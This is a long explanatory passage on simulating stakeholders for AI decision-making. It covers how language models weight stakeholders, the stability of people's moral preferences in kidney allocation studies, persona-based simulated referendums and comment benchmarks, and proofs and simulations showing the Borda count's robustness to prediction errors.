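A designer needs to get both the panel and the weights right. No voting rule can recover the views of people nobody asked, and even a perfectly drawn panel wouldn't settle the choice between A and B, because the winner depends on whether the staff get 25% or 46% of the weight.

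### When a language model chooses the weights

A designer who asks a language model for the best option overall, without giving weights, leaves the model to decide how much weight to give each stakeholder. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, measured two models' default weights by having them rank shareholders, employees, customers, communities and sustainability by priority in eight business decisions, 50 times each. In one case, about cutting costs, shareholders wanted aggressive cuts, employees wanted no layoffs and customers wanted the same service. The scenario gave no reason to favour any of them.

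The models were two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The base version, before instruction tuning, put shareholders first in 69% of samples and customers first in 8%. The instruction-tuned version put shareholders first in 28% and customers first in 42%.

The tuned model favoured different stakeholders from the base model but was hardly more balanced. Park gave each stakeholder five points for first place, down to one for last, and scaled the points so that they added up to 1. Park then added up the stakeholders' distances from 0.2, the score each would get under equal treatment. The total would be 0.4 for a model that produced the same ranking every time. It was 0.316 for the base model and 0.300 for the tuned one.

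These are small, older models, and Park didn't run the ranking test on commercial ones, so the percentages are little evidence of what a current assistant would do. But a designer who leaves out the weights can't assume that the model will apply neutral ones. Switching to a new version of the model could also change whose interests come first, without anyone at the organisation deciding that they should.

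Park argues that better prompts can't solve this, because the model's developer has limited how far its recommendations can move. To support this, he cites a different experiment, in which he added pressures such as looming bankruptcy to choices between two options. The pressures reversed the tuned Llama model's usual choice in 9% of cases, GPT-5 mini's in 25% and Claude Haiku 4.5's in 2%. But many of them favoured options that a developer may have good reason to make a model resist, such as running a food plant while contamination rose. The experiment also doesn't test whether a model would follow a plain instruction to give employees 30% of the weight.

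Even acceptable hidden weights may change from one evaluation to the next. In *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied language models that judge travel plans for groups of two to eight people. They rewrote each of 60 plans in 55 ways without changing its contents. In one case, discussing the same three travellers in a different order moved a judge's score from 3.5 to 5.5, even though this judge always gave identical texts the same score.

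A single overall judge estimates how satisfied each traveller would be and also decides how much each one's satisfaction should count. If its weights are unstable, they distort the score most when stakeholders disagree. Suppose a plan satisfies one traveller at 9 out of 10 and another at 3. Equal weights give the plan a score of 6, but a 60:40 split gives 6.6 if it favours the happier traveller and 5.4 if it favours the other. If both travellers were at 6, the score would be 6 with any of these weights.

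As a remedy, Zheng and colleagues propose DecompR, which separates setting the weights from estimating satisfaction. A program sets the weights from the travellers' requests before it receives any plan. Evaluators then estimate each traveller's satisfaction separately, and a fixed formula combines the estimates.

DecompR gives more weight to people whose needs are harder to meet. In an invented example, a traveller with four strict requirements gets 67% of the weight, and two companions who are easier to satisfy get 24% and 9%. A plan that satisfies the three at 0.40, 0.80 and 0.95 scores 0.72 with equal weights but only 0.55 with DecompR's, because the lower score gives more weight to how poorly the plan serves the first traveller. People may learn to describe their preferences as strict requirements to gain more weight.

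For stability, it mattered that the weights were fixed, but not much which ones they were. With eight travellers, the variance that rewording alone caused was as follows:

| Scoring method | Variance of the score |
|---|---|
| One overall score | 1.57 |
| Judge states each person's satisfaction and weight | 0.96 |
| Same satisfaction estimates, equal weights | 0.72 |
| Same satisfaction estimates, DecompR weights | 0.75 |

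Much of the improvement came from making the judge rate each traveller, even without fixed weights. With that method, changes in the weights explained only 2% to 7% of the variance, though they could still change which of two similar plans scored higher.

Zheng and colleagues also used the scores to train a travel-planning model. Training with DecompR produced higher average satisfaction than training with one overall score (7.07 against 6.50) and better results on a fairness measure (49.8 against 46.4). They didn't train a model with equal weights, so the benefit may have come from fixed weights and separate estimates rather than from favouring people with difficult needs. The study covers only travel.

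Weighted Borda already keeps predicting stakeholders' preferences separate from weighting them if each simulated stakeholder ranks the options independently and ordinary code adds up the weighted points. The designer loses this separation by asking a language model to read all the rankings and pick a winner, or to suggest new weights for each decision.

### Manipulating who counts

Fixed weights are stable, but the person who fixes them may have a favourite outcome. Baum mainly argues that the people who design a vote can bias it at every stage. They can limit standing to people who are likely to agree with them, ask loaded questions, or combine the answers in a way that favours one side. This need not look improper, because several weighting schemes are usually defensible. A designer can work out which one gives the desired result and then offer a respectable reason for choosing it. In the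 food example, a designer could cite the staff's responsibility to get A or the equality of groups to get B.

Manipulation can continue after the rules are in place. Baum considers a future in which some AI systems have moral standing and a vote, and warns that their owners could dominate the result by copying them. Today's simulated stakeholders have no such claim to a vote, but they are just as easy to copy. If each one gets a vote, adding 50 nearly identical shareholders adds 50 votes. Fixed group weights prevent this because the copies only divide the shareholders' total further. A designer could still invent a new group for the copies.

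If a vote decides who takes part, someone must first decide who can cast that vote. At 412 Food Rescue, the participants set the weights themselves, but the researchers had already recruited them.

One reply to Baum is that designers who reject voting can manipulate their systems too. Someone who builds a machine to maximise happiness must decide whose happiness counts and how to measure it. Baum accepts both this and that some attempts to change a vote are good, such as campaigns for women's suffrage. He argues that designers need some ethical standard from outside the vote, but he doesn't conclude that they should abandon voting. He suggests hybrid systems in which people vote only within limits that protect against very bad results. A food charity might, for instance, guarantee every pantry a minimum supply and let the simulated vote distribute the rest.

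Sortition also helps, since a designer who draws a panel by lottery can't pick its members by hand. But the designer still chooses the quotas. DemPO's seven attributes don't include income or political views, so a panel could meet every quota and still be heavily skewed on either.

The most practical protection is to publish the groups and weights before the system makes any decisions, then report how often another reasonable set of weights would have changed the winner. Arguments about the weights matter little if the winner would rarely have changed, but if it would often have changed, the people affected can see that the choice of weights is deciding the outcomes and can question whoever made it.

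## Building the simulated stakeholders

After deciding who gets a vote, the designer needs a model of each voter that can rank the options. The designer can build the model from a person's answers to example questions or from data on a group, or can instruct a language model to act as a certain type of stakeholder.

| Source | Data it needs | What it produces | How it usually goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
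| A person's own answers | Dozens of choices from each person, preferably over several sessions | A score for any option, and so a full ranking | People change their answers, and simple models miss the rules they use |
| Data on a group | The pooled choices of its members, or a description of what the group values | One set of scores for the whole group | Disagreement inside the group disappears |
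| A language model playing a role | A description of the person or group, sometimes with example choices | A choice, a ranking or a written argument | The answers depend on the language model as much as on the group |

When a model represents one person, that person can inspect it and refuse to let it vote, as participants at the food charity could. A model of "labour unions" doesn't represent any one person, so someone else has to check whether it is accurate.

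### A person's own answers

The most detailed tests of individual models concern donated kidneys. People disagree about which facts about a patient should count in deciding who gets one. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. Their larger study described each patient by the years of life they would gain from a transplant, their elderly dependents, their time on the waiting list, the hours they could work afterwards and their level of obesity.

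Participants answered 60 questions in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the questions appeared in every session, with the patients and features reordered so that participants would be less likely to recognise the questions. The researchers intended three of the six to be easy and three to be hard.

The 52 people who answered at least 300 questions in total picked their usual patient about 99% of the time or more on the easy questions and 86% to 88% of the time on the hard ones. Only five people never changed their answer to any of the six questions.

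This limits how accurate an individual model can be. If someone picks patient A 86% of the time, a model that always gives the same answer to that question can be right at most 86% of the time. The food charity's models averaged 83% accuracy, so they may have been closer to the achievable maximum than they seem, although they dealt with a different kind of decision.

Haste doesn't seem to explain the changes. On one hard question, people took an average of 13.7 seconds to give answers that differed from their usual choice and 9.1 seconds to give the rest. They were least consistent when their other answers implied that the two patients had about equal priority. Some may have been indifferent between the two, in which case their answers would change even if their values were stable. Designers can't just leave out close calls, because those questions reveal the most about how a person trades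 one factor against another.

Boerstler and colleagues also looked for changes in people's overall approach. They fitted a separate model to each session and counted how often two models would choose the same patient across all 5.76 million possible questions. With linear models, the averages were:

| Models compared | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Different sessions of an invented participant who always applies the same rules | 89.3% |
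| Different sessions of the same real person | 82.7% |
| Different people | 77.7% |

The invented participant favoured whoever had waited longer, then broke ties by dependents, years gained and so on. Predictions from models of this participant still differed on about a tenth of the questions, so one session of 60 answers isn't enough to determine even a completely consistent person's preferences. Real people varied more than that.

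Models of the same person built from different days' sessions agreed only five points more often than models of different people. This surprisingly small gap probably understates the real difference, because the researchers used one session per model when comparing people with themselves but all of a person's sessions when comparing different people. Models built from fewer answers contain more random error, which lowers their agreement.

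*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) found similar instability in a larger survey, which described patients by eight features, including past violent crimes, drinks per day before diagnosis and the chance that the patient's body would reject the kidney. Of the 1,410 participants, 404 gave valid answers in at least three sessions. On average, they changed their answers to repeated questions between 6% and 20% of the time, and they were steadiest when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient. When participants' answers and apparent decision rules shifted, models' error rates in predicting them were 5% to 16% higher than for stable participants, and grew over time.

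Keswani and colleagues found that some participants came to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on, while others varied without any clear direction. If someone has thought harder about the question and settled on a simpler principle, a designer might want to use their latest answers. If someone is tired, an average over several days would be better. But participants could drop a feature out of reflection or boredom, and a list of their choices doesn't show which.

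The practical lesson is to spread the questions over several sessions, repeat some of them, and ask people to explain the answers that change. This takes more of their time, and more of them will drop out. Boerstler and colleagues think a single session may be good enough where the stakes are low or most people have clear preferences, but not for policies on who gets a kidney. Their participants had no stake in the decision, so patients and surgeons might answer more consistently or less consistently than they did.

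### Rules of thumb and linear models

Even a person who never changes an answer may be hard to model. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) reports interviews in which people imagined deciding who gets a kidney and chose one patient from each of three pairs. Several used shortcuts. Some cared whether a patient had any dependents but not how many. Others counted the features that favoured each patient and picked the one with more, a method psychologists call tallying.

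A linear model can't represent either shortcut. Suppose someone thinks that having children to care for matters more than five extra years of life, but that the number of children is irrelevant. This person would choose a patient with one child over a childless patient who would gain five more years. They would also choose a patient with one child over a patient with two, if the patient with one child would gain five more years. Both choices trade off one child against five years. A linear model's prediction depends only on these differences, so it must be the same for both choices and will be wrong for one of them.

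Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, propose a model with two stages. It first transforms each feature with a rule that it learns from the person's answers, then combines the results. In one version, the probability of choosing patient x over patient z is

σ(Σⱼ [hⱼ(xⱼ) − hⱼ(zⱼ)]),

where xⱼ is the value of feature j for patient x, hⱼ is the learned rule for that feature, and σ is an S-shaped curve that turns a score into a probability. The linear model is the special case in which every rule multiplies the feature by a fixed weight. For the person above, the rule for children would be a step, with one value for no children and a higher value for any number of them. The rule for one feature can also depend on the value of another.

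Cousins and colleagues report that their method predicts kidney decisions about as accurately as earlier models, or better. Linear models are therefore often a fair approximation, and the main benefit of the new method is that people can recognise their own reasoning in it. That matters if they have to approve the model. One interviewee worried that AI systems "don't think like a human".

However, similar average accuracy can hide a pattern in the errors. A linear model of the person above would go wrong in the same direction whenever large families came up. If many voters use the same shortcut, their models will share the error, and voting won't cancel it.

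Tallying raises a further difficulty, because someone who tallies may have no consistent ranking to predict. Take three patients whom a voter compares on three features:

| Patient | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | best | worst | middle |
| Q | middle | best | worst |
| R | worst | middle | best |

P beats Q on two features, Q beats R on two, and R beats P on two. Majorities in an election can form the same kind of cycle, but this one occurs within one person's preferences. A ballot has to put one of the three first, so any ranking the model produces will contradict at least one of the voter's own choices.

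### When someone would reject every option

A choice between two options also doesn't show how good either one is. Someone who thinks both are terrible still has to pick one, so the model learns only which is less bad.

Asking more questions of the same kind won't fix this, because in the models above, the chance of picking x over z depends only on the difference between their scores, u(x) − u(z). Adding any constant to every score leaves the predictions unchanged. A voter who is happy with every option and a voter who would reject them all can therefore have identical models, and when the system counts their ballots, both appear to support the winner.

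*What if I Don't Like any of the Choices?* (2020) raises a broader version of this objection. It examines the algorithms that assign students to schools and argues that participation through individual preferences may hold back social and distributive justice. For instance, a family can rank the schools in its district, but it can't use that ranking to demand better ones. The paper treats individual preferences as a useful signal and argues for more expressive and inclusive forms of participation alongside them.

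Asking stakeholders only where something should go does little harm when a truck of bread needs a destination today, because throwing the bread away is rarely anyone's first choice. It would matter much more in a vote on where to build an incinerator, because the people nearby may not want one at all.

A simple partial remedy is to let people answer "neither" and to estimate a cut-off score below which each person rejects an option. "None of these" can then appear on the simulated ballot and could win, so someone must decide beforehand what happens if it does. People still can't use such a ballot to propose a new option. That takes a meeting, an interview or at least a blank space on the form.

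### Data on a group

Asking every voter dozens of questions is often impractical, so designers may build one model for a whole group. Freedman and colleagues did this with the kidney exchange survey mentioned earlier in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020). As *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020) explains, they scored each type of patient by fitting the Bradley-Terry model to the pooled answers. In that model, a respondent picks a type with score pᵢ over one with score pⱼ with probability pᵢ/(pᵢ + pⱼ). If the scores are 3 and 2, the first type should win 60% of comparisons.

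Pooling needs only a few answers from each person, and random mistakes tend to average out. But the result doesn't describe any one person, and it can only be as representative as the sample. Freedman and colleagues called their study a proof of concept and advised against using its weights in a real exchange. Their survey, for example, used only two ages for patients. They wanted a real system to include the views of patients, donors, surgeons and other hospital staff.

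A designer can also describe what a group values without collecting any choices. Vineis, Perelli and Tolomei, in *A Participatory Learning Framework for Multi-Stakeholder Decision-Making*, give each type of stakeholder a reward function, which assigns a value between 0 and 1 to every combination of an action and its outcome. A separate model predicts how likely each outcome is. The stakeholder's score for an action is then the average of these values, weighted by the probabilities:

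score(a) = Σₒ P(o | a) · q(a, o),

where P(o | a) is the chance of outcome o after action a, and q is the stakeholder's reward.

In a hypothetical lending example, a bank values a repaid loan at 1, a default at 0 and a refusal at 0.4. If the applicant has a 70% chance of repaying, lending scores 0.7, so the bank's model ranks it above refusing. At a 30% chance, lending scores 0.3 and the order reverses. The bank's values stay fixed while the forecast changes, so nobody has to question the bank again for each applicant. But a bad forecast distorts every stakeholder's ranking at once.

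The rewards, which stakeholders can supply or the designer can generate from rules, are the weak point. Vineis and colleagues assume that the rewards reflect genuine preferences, which is reasonable if real borrowers and lenders set them. If the designer sets them, the votes of "the bank" and "the applicant" both reflect the designer's opinions.

### Language models trained on people's choices

A language model can combine some data on real people with the general knowledge it gained in training. *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo, 2024), an early test of this, used 8,719 choices that 267 volunteers had made between pairs of policy proposals. The 67 proposals came from the programmes of Lula and Bolsonaro, the two main candidates in Brazil's 2022 presidential election.

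They fine-tuned six language models on data from half of the volunteers, adjusting part of each model to reproduce those people's choices. Every training example paired a choice with details such as the person's age, sex, education, location and political views. The models then predicted the other half's choices from such details alone. The best one, Llama 2 7B, was right 76.7% of the time, and three others were right about 70%.

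Gudiño and colleagues compared these results with a party-line rule, which predicts that left-wing people always choose proposals from Lula's programme and conservatives always choose Bolsonaro's. They divided the choices by the voter's politics and the source of the winning proposal, which gave four comparisons for each model. The language models did better in 21 of the 24. When left-wing volunteers chose a Lula proposal, for example, the rule predicted it 71% of the time and every language model at least 80%. The models also predicted choices between two proposals from the same candidate, which the rule cannot do, with 65% to 77% accuracy.

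This shows that the models learned more than party loyalty, but the rule is easy to beat. Some proposals are popular with nearly everyone, so a program that always picked the more popular one would also do better than chance. Comparing the language models with that program would be a harder test of whether they had learned anything about individuals.

The second part of the study concerned the population's preferences as a whole. For each proposal, Gudiño and colleagues calculated a win rate:

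win rate = times people chose the proposal / times it appeared in a pair.

Ranking the proposals by win rate approximates the Borda order, as it does for a pooled reward model. The researchers then trained a language model on a small sample of volunteers and added its predictions for some of the people outside the sample. They used R² to measure how well the win rates from the combined sample matched those of all 267 volunteers. R² is 100% when one set of rates is an exact straight-line function of the other.

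With 5% of the volunteers, the sample alone had an R² of about 30%, and adding the language models' predictions raised it to about 75%. With 25% of the volunteers, the gain was 7 to 10 percentage points. The improvement was large for the smallest sample because 5% of the volunteers is only about 13 people. They made about 430 choices in total, so each proposal appeared only about 13 times. Win rates from so few appearances are mostly noise, and almost any sensible way of filling the gaps would help.

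Changing which personal details the models simulating voters received made little difference to the population results, so the models may have learned mostly which proposals were popular. Predictions improved the results more when the models had some of a person's own choices. If a designer can ask people a few questions, the answers are probably more useful than a demographic profile.

All six models also predicted liberals more accurately than conservatives and centrists, and graduates more accurately than people without degrees, even after Gudiño and colleagues balanced the training data. In a simulated vote, conservatives' ballots would therefore contain more errors, and giving every group its proper weight wouldn't correct this. Some of the models were also sensitive to the order of the options, in some cases giving the same answer less than 70% of the time after the two proposals swapped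 places. These models are old and newer ones may do better, but any designer can easily run this check.

### Personas

Many systems simulate stakeholders from descriptions, without training. In *Addressing the alignment problem in transportation policy making*, Yan, Dai and Nie (2025) held a simulated referendum with one persona for each of Chicago's 77 community areas. The personas chose among 27 transport policies, which covered every combination of three sales tax rates, three fares and three fees for drivers. Each persona received estimates of travel times and costs, considered how the policies would affect its community's spending money and access to jobs and shops, and ranked its top five. An instant runoff determined the winner.

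Yan and colleagues ran ten rounds with GPT-4o and ten with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They then repeated the vote after giving the personas local data on matters such as income and use of public transport. They also ran a version with GPT-4o in which a generic average resident replaced the communities. The winners were:

| Voters | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| 77 communities | Policy 10 in all ten rounds | Policy 1 in six, policy 10 in four |
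| 77 communities with local data | Policy 10 in eight, policy 11 in two | Policy 1 in eight, policy 4 in two |
| Average resident | Policy 10 in eight, policy 11 in two | Not reported |

Policy 10 keeps Chicago's 1% sales tax for transport, with a $0.75 fare and a $0.50 fee for drivers. Policy 1 is the same except that it halves the tax. With local data, no policy won with both language models. But when Yan and colleagues tried three kinds of ballot with the GPT-4o personas, policy 10 won under all of them. In this experiment, the choice of language model affected the result more than the way votes were counted.

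The GPT-4o personas also had very similar preferences. In the version with local data, almost every first choice went to a policy with a 1% tax, although the share of households earning under $25,000 ranged from 6% to 70% across the communities. Simulating 77 communities made the referendum look more representative, but the winners were the same as for the average resident. Claude's personas varied much more, but that doesn't show they were more accurate, because Yan and colleagues didn't compare either set with the preferences of real Chicagoans.

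Some of the predicted patterns make intuitive sense, such as less support for taxes in poorer communities. This is weak evidence that the predictions are accurate, because a stereotype of poor neighbourhoods would produce the same pattern. Distinguishing a good prediction from a stereotype requires knowing what people in those places want.

*DOCKET*, a benchmark by Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026), makes that kind of comparison with written arguments. US federal agencies must publish most proposed rules and invite comments before making them final. The researchers collected 42.3 million comments from 2016 to 2026 and selected 558 sets of proposals and comments for a test. They gave the proposals to five language models and asked how the rules should change, first without a persona and then with seven stakeholder personas, such as a labour union.

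Another language model broke the comments into separate claims and judged whether each generated claim matched a real one. In a blind check of 52 pairs, its judgments matched a person's 87% of the time. Without personas, 18% to 30% of the generated claims matched a real commenter's claim about the same proposal. Personas raised this by at most 2.2 percentage points. They also increased the share of real claims that the models reproduced, from 38% to 60% for GPT-5, but mostly because the models wrote several times as many claims when given personas.

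Spangher and colleagues then looked at cases where a generated claim and a real one addressed the same point, and counted how often they took the same side. Labour unions had the lowest rate of agreement in eight of the ten conditions, which were the five models with and without personas. For the three OpenAI models, personas made little difference:

| Model | Agreement with labour, no persona | Agreement with labour, seven personas |
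|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 38% | 43% |
| GPT-5 mini | 48% | 47% |
| GPT-5 | 61% | 56% |

Personas changed the two Llama models' agreement with labour by 10 to 18 points, raising it from 26% for the larger model and lowering it to 36% for the smaller one. The models usually agreed most with government or industry. Spangher and colleagues point out that labour may also be unpopular with other human commenters. In their figures for groups with at least ten comparisons, human commenters agreed least with advocacy organisations, at 71%, so the evidence on how humans treat labour's claims may be thin. Overall, human commenters agreed with one another 75% of the time, more than any of the models agreed with them.

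The content of the comments helps to explain the gap. About three-quarters of labour's claims in the benchmark concerned safety, compared with 6% of the models' claims. Of GPT-5 mini's claims, 60% were about procedure, against 16% for humans, and fewer than 1% drew on experience, against 6%. Only 5% of its claims opposed a proposal outright, while 30% of human claims did. A persona that so rarely opposes proposals would poorly represent anyone who dislikes all the choices, even on a ballot that lets voters say so.

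Older studies were more encouraging. Argyle and colleagues found in 2023 that demographic descriptions moved GPT-3's survey answers towards those of the groups described. To explain the difference, Spangher and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that the legal language of a proposed rule pulls a model towards the way lawyers and officials write, while an ordinary survey question doesn't. Giving GPT-5 relevant facts and evidence from other public comments raised the share of matching claims from 18% to 25%, a larger increase than personas produced. The models may therefore have lacked information about what these groups care about rather than instructions to speak for them.

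The agreement figures measure which side a claim takes, and a persona that takes the wrong side would probably vote the wrong way too. Writing a comment is still a different task from ranking options, and a persona might vote correctly for the wrong reasons. The results are a good reason to compare a persona with real members of the group before letting it vote on behalf of unions, tenants or patients.

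### One voter for a divided group

Even an accurate persona can misrepresent its group if the members disagree. Suppose residents hold 55 of 100 votes and local businesses hold 45. The residents split 60 to 40 in favour of plan A over plan B, and all the businesses prefer B.

| Simulated voters | A | B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model of every member | 33 | 67 | B |
| One persona for each group | 55 | 45 | A |

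The residents' persona correctly predicts what most residents want, but it casts the whole group's weight for A, including the 22 votes of residents who prefer B. As a result, A wins with the support of only a third of the vote. The same thing happens when one model represents each country, as in some experiments on self-driving cars.

Adding personas with the same description doesn't help. If the language model gives its most likely answer each time, 20 copies of "a typical resident" will all choose the same option. Making its answers more random would produce some votes for other options, but their number would depend on the model and the randomness setting rather than on the residents. More specific descriptions help only if they mention what divides people. If drivers and bus passengers disagree, personas that differ only in age and sex won't reflect that disagreement.

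A better solution is to let the group divide its vote. For the Borda count, the designer needs to know only what share of the group prefers each option to each other one. The group's points for option x are

w · Σ s(x, y),

where w is the group's weight, s(x, y) is the share of members who prefer x to y, and the sum covers every other option y. This gives exactly the same total as counting all the members' ballots separately with equal weights. In the example, it gives A 55 × 0.6 = 33 points from the residents and B 22. The shares have to come from real people, through a survey or individual models of a representative sample.

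A model trained on the group's pooled choices also produces a figure like 60%, but the figure can mean two things. Perhaps 60% of residents always prefer A, in which case the other 40% should count as votes for B. Or every resident may lean towards A but answer inconsistently, in which case A should get nearly all the weight. If each person answers each question only once, the pooled answers can look the same in both cases.

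Asking people the same question several times can separate disagreement between people from inconsistency in each person's answers. On one of Boerstler and colleagues' hard questions about which patient should get a kidney, 53% of answers favoured one patient and 47% the other, but people gave their own usual answer 86% of the time on average. Most of the near-even split was therefore real disagreement between people, which simulating the group as a single voter would have erased.

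## Counting predicted rankings with the Borda count

A simulated vote counts predicted rankings, so its result may differ from what the voters' true rankings would have produced. Kahng and colleagues asked which voting rules usually give the same result with predicted rankings as with true ones. They proved that the Borda count does when the options' true scores are far enough apart, but that pairwise-majority rules can fail to do so even when the majorities are clear.

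The proofs assume that the models err independently of each other. This is a reasonable starting point for models trained separately on each person's answers, but much less reasonable for personas that all run on one language model.

### The Mallows model of prediction errors

Kahng and colleagues describe errors with the Mallows model, in which a predicted ranking becomes less likely the more pairs of options it reverses. If a voter's true ranking is σ\*, the probability of predicting the ranking σ is

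Pr[σ | σ\*] = φ^d(σ, σ\*) / Z.

Here d is the Kendall tau distance, the number of pairs that the two rankings put in opposite order, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The parameter φ sets the amount of error. Each reversed pair multiplies the probability by φ, so predictions are almost always right when φ is near 0, and every ranking is equally likely when φ is 1.

For a voter whose true ranking is ABC, φ = 0.5 gives these probabilities:

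| Predicted ranking | Pairs reversed | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| ABC | 0 | 38% |
| ACB or BAC | 1 | 19% each |
| BCA or CAB | 2 | 10% each |
| CBA | 3 | 5% |

The probabilities of the rankings that put A above B add up to 67%. For any two neighbours in the true ranking, the chance of predicting their order correctly is 1/(1 + φ). The model is less likely to reverse options that are further apart, so it puts A above C 76% of the time.

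Statisticians usually apply the Mallows model to a group of people who are all trying to guess one correct ranking. In *Modal Ranking*, Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah study that kind of problem and single out a different rule, which returns the most common complete ranking. That rule would be no use at the food charity, where voters really disagree and, with 380 recipients, hardly any two predicted rankings would be identical. Because voters disagree, Kahng and colleagues give each one a separate true ranking and apply the random errors to that.

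### From measured accuracy to φ

A designer can't observe φ directly but can measure β, the share of pairwise questions that the models predict correctly. Kahng and colleagues put β at about 0.9 for the food charity. (Lee and colleagues' published test of the charity's learned models gave an average of 83%.)

The simplest approach would be to treat β as the accuracy for neighbouring options and solve β = 1/(1 + φ). With β at 0.9, φ would be only 0.11, and the models would almost never confuse options 30 places apart. That seems too optimistic, because the test questions mostly compare options that aren't neighbours. Kahng and colleagues add a second number, κ, and assume that the measured accuracy applies to a voter's first choice and the option in place κ. They prove that

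β = κ/(1 − φ^κ) − (κ − 1)/(1 − φ^(κ−1)).

They found no simple way to turn this round and calculate φ from β and κ, so they proved an upper bound instead:

φ ≤ ((1 − β)/β)^(1/(2κ − 1)).

With β at 0.9, solving the equation numerically shows how loose the bound is:

| κ | Actual φ | Upper bound on φ | Accuracy for neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.48 | 90% |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.89 | 58% |

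A model with 90% accuracy may therefore rank neighbours very well or do little better than guessing. Kahng and colleagues aim for a result that holds whatever the right κ is, and they don't claim that real test questions compare first place with place κ.

### Why Borda tolerates independent errors

Their first theorem concerns two options, x and x′, and n voters. It holds for any β above ½ and any positive number ε, however small. There is a constant T, which depends only on β and ε, such that if

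- s is at least T · κ · log κ, and
- x's average Borda score on the true rankings is at least 2s points higher than that of x′,

then x also scores higher on the predicted rankings with a probability of at least 1 − εⁿ. If ε is 0.5, for example, the chance of a swap is at most one in 1,024 with ten voters and about one in a million with 20. In words, Borda is very unlikely to reverse two options that are well apart, and adding voters quickly makes a reversal less likely.

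The proof has three steps:

1. In a single predicted ranking, the chance that an option lands s or more places too low is at most φ^s/(1 − φ). The same limit applies to landing too high. Large errors are therefore rare.
2. For an option's average score to fall by s, the n models must together place it n · s ranks too low. Since the errors are independent, the probabilities multiply, and any particular way of dividing those ranks among the voters has a probability of at most φ^(ns)/(1 − φ)ⁿ. More voters means more ways of dividing them, but if s is large enough the probability shrinks faster than the number of ways grows.
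3. Two options whose averages are 2s apart can swap only if the higher one falls by at least s or the lower one rises by at least s. Both are unlikely, so a swap is too.

The proof also gives an explicit limit on the chance of a swap:

2 · [2e(n + ns − 1)/(n − 1) · φ^s/(1 − φ)]ⁿ.

For 23 equally weighted voters and φ = 0.71, this limit is useful only when the two options are at least about 35 points apart. At 40 points, it caps the chance of a swap at less than one in a million.

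On a list of 380 recipients, average scores can range from 0 to 379, so 40 points is about a tenth of the range. An unsuitable recipient is therefore very unlikely to reach the top through random errors. But the average gap between adjacent recipients in the final order is at most one point, so the theorem does not guarantee that the first recommendation belongs above the second. This is a good reason to show a dispatcher a list of twelve rather than a single winner.

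Kahng and colleagues expect the proof that Borda has this kind of protection to extend to other rules that give fixed points for each place, as long as every place earns more than the one below it.

### How errors can flip a majority

The second theorem covers every pairwise-majority rule, such as ranked pairs and the Kemeny rule. It holds for any φ between 0 and 1 and any list of three or more options. With enough voters, there is a set of true rankings whose majorities are large for every pair and form a consistent order, but the predicted rankings almost certainly produce a different consistent order.

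A small case with φ = 0.5 shows how this happens. Suppose 55 voters rank four options x, y, z, w, and 45 rank them y, z, w, x. In the first group x and y are neighbours, so each model keeps x above y with probability 1/1.5, or 67%. In the second group they are at opposite ends, and a model wrongly puts x above y only 16% of the time. The expected predicted vote for x over y is

55 × 0.667 + 45 × 0.162 ≈ 44.

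| Comparison | True votes for the first option | Expected predicted votes |
|---|---|---|
| x against y | 55 | 44 |
| x against z | 55 | 53 |
| x against w | 55 | 61 |
| y against z | 100 | 67 |
| y against w | 100 | 76 |
| z against w | 100 | 67 |

The true majorities give the order x, y, z, w, but the expected predicted majorities give y, x, z, w. The errors in the two groups don't cancel, because x loses about 18 votes from its supporters and gains only about 7 from its opponents.

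More voters make this worse. With 100 voters, y beats x in the predicted vote about nine times in ten, and with 1,000 in the same proportions it wins almost every time. x would need the true support of about 67% of voters to stay ahead of y on average. With more accurate models that ordered neighbours correctly 90% of the time, x would need only about 55%.

### What the comparison leaves out

In the same example, the average Borda scores are:

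| Option | True rankings | Predicted rankings, expected |
|---|---|---|
| x | 1.65 | 1.58 |
| y | 2.45 | 1.99 |
| z | 1.45 | 1.47 |
| w | 0.45 | 0.96 |

The prediction errors pull the scores towards the middle without changing their order, as the first theorem suggests. However, Borda ranks y above x even with perfect predictions. If x should win because a majority prefers it to every other option, then a majority rule applied to the predicted rankings picks the wrong winner nine times in ten, and Borda does so almost every time.

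So Borda's result is stable under prediction errors, but it may not be the result the majority prefers. Whether that stability is an advantage depends on which result one wants, and no theorem about prediction errors can determine that. Kahng and colleagues say their two results aren't directly comparable, because one measures the gap between options in Borda points and the other in head-to-head votes, but they still conclude that Borda scoring is inherently more robust to random errors.

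A fairer comparison would use a case where both methods prefer x to y on the true rankings. It isn't hard to construct one with ten options and 100 voters:

- 15 voters put x first and y last
- 40 put x fifth and y sixth
- 45 put y fourth and x seventh.

Here x has a majority of 55 to 45 and also leads on Borda, by 0.40 points on average. With φ = 0.5, x's expected predicted vote falls to just under 49, so the majority tends to flip, but x still leads on Borda, by 0.24 points. The 15 voters who see a huge difference between the options are very easy to predict, and Borda gives their large gap more weight than the 40 narrow preferences that the models often get wrong.

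This example makes a better case for Borda than the 55/45 one, because here the majority rule fails by its own standard. But it doesn't show how often such cases arise in practice. The food charity's stakeholders agreed on most principles, and when voters largely agree, both kinds of rule should usually pick the same options.

Borda can also fail when the margin is small, however many voters there are. Suppose 67% of voters rank four options x, y, z, w and 33% rank them z, y, w, x. On the true rankings, x beats y by 2.01 to 2.00. With φ = 0.5, y's expected score on the predicted rankings is very slightly higher than x's, because errors move an option at the top of a ranking further towards the middle than one in second place. This is why the theorem requires a gap between the options as well as a large number of voters.

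### The simulation

The first theorem doesn't give a value for T, so Kahng and colleagues also ran a simulation with 100 voters and 40 options. They drew each voter's true ranking by adding Mallows errors to one fixed order of the options or, for some voters, to its reverse. They then added a second round of errors to produce predicted rankings, repeated this many times, and counted how often Borda swapped each pair of options. They tried nine values of φ, from 0.1 to 0.9.

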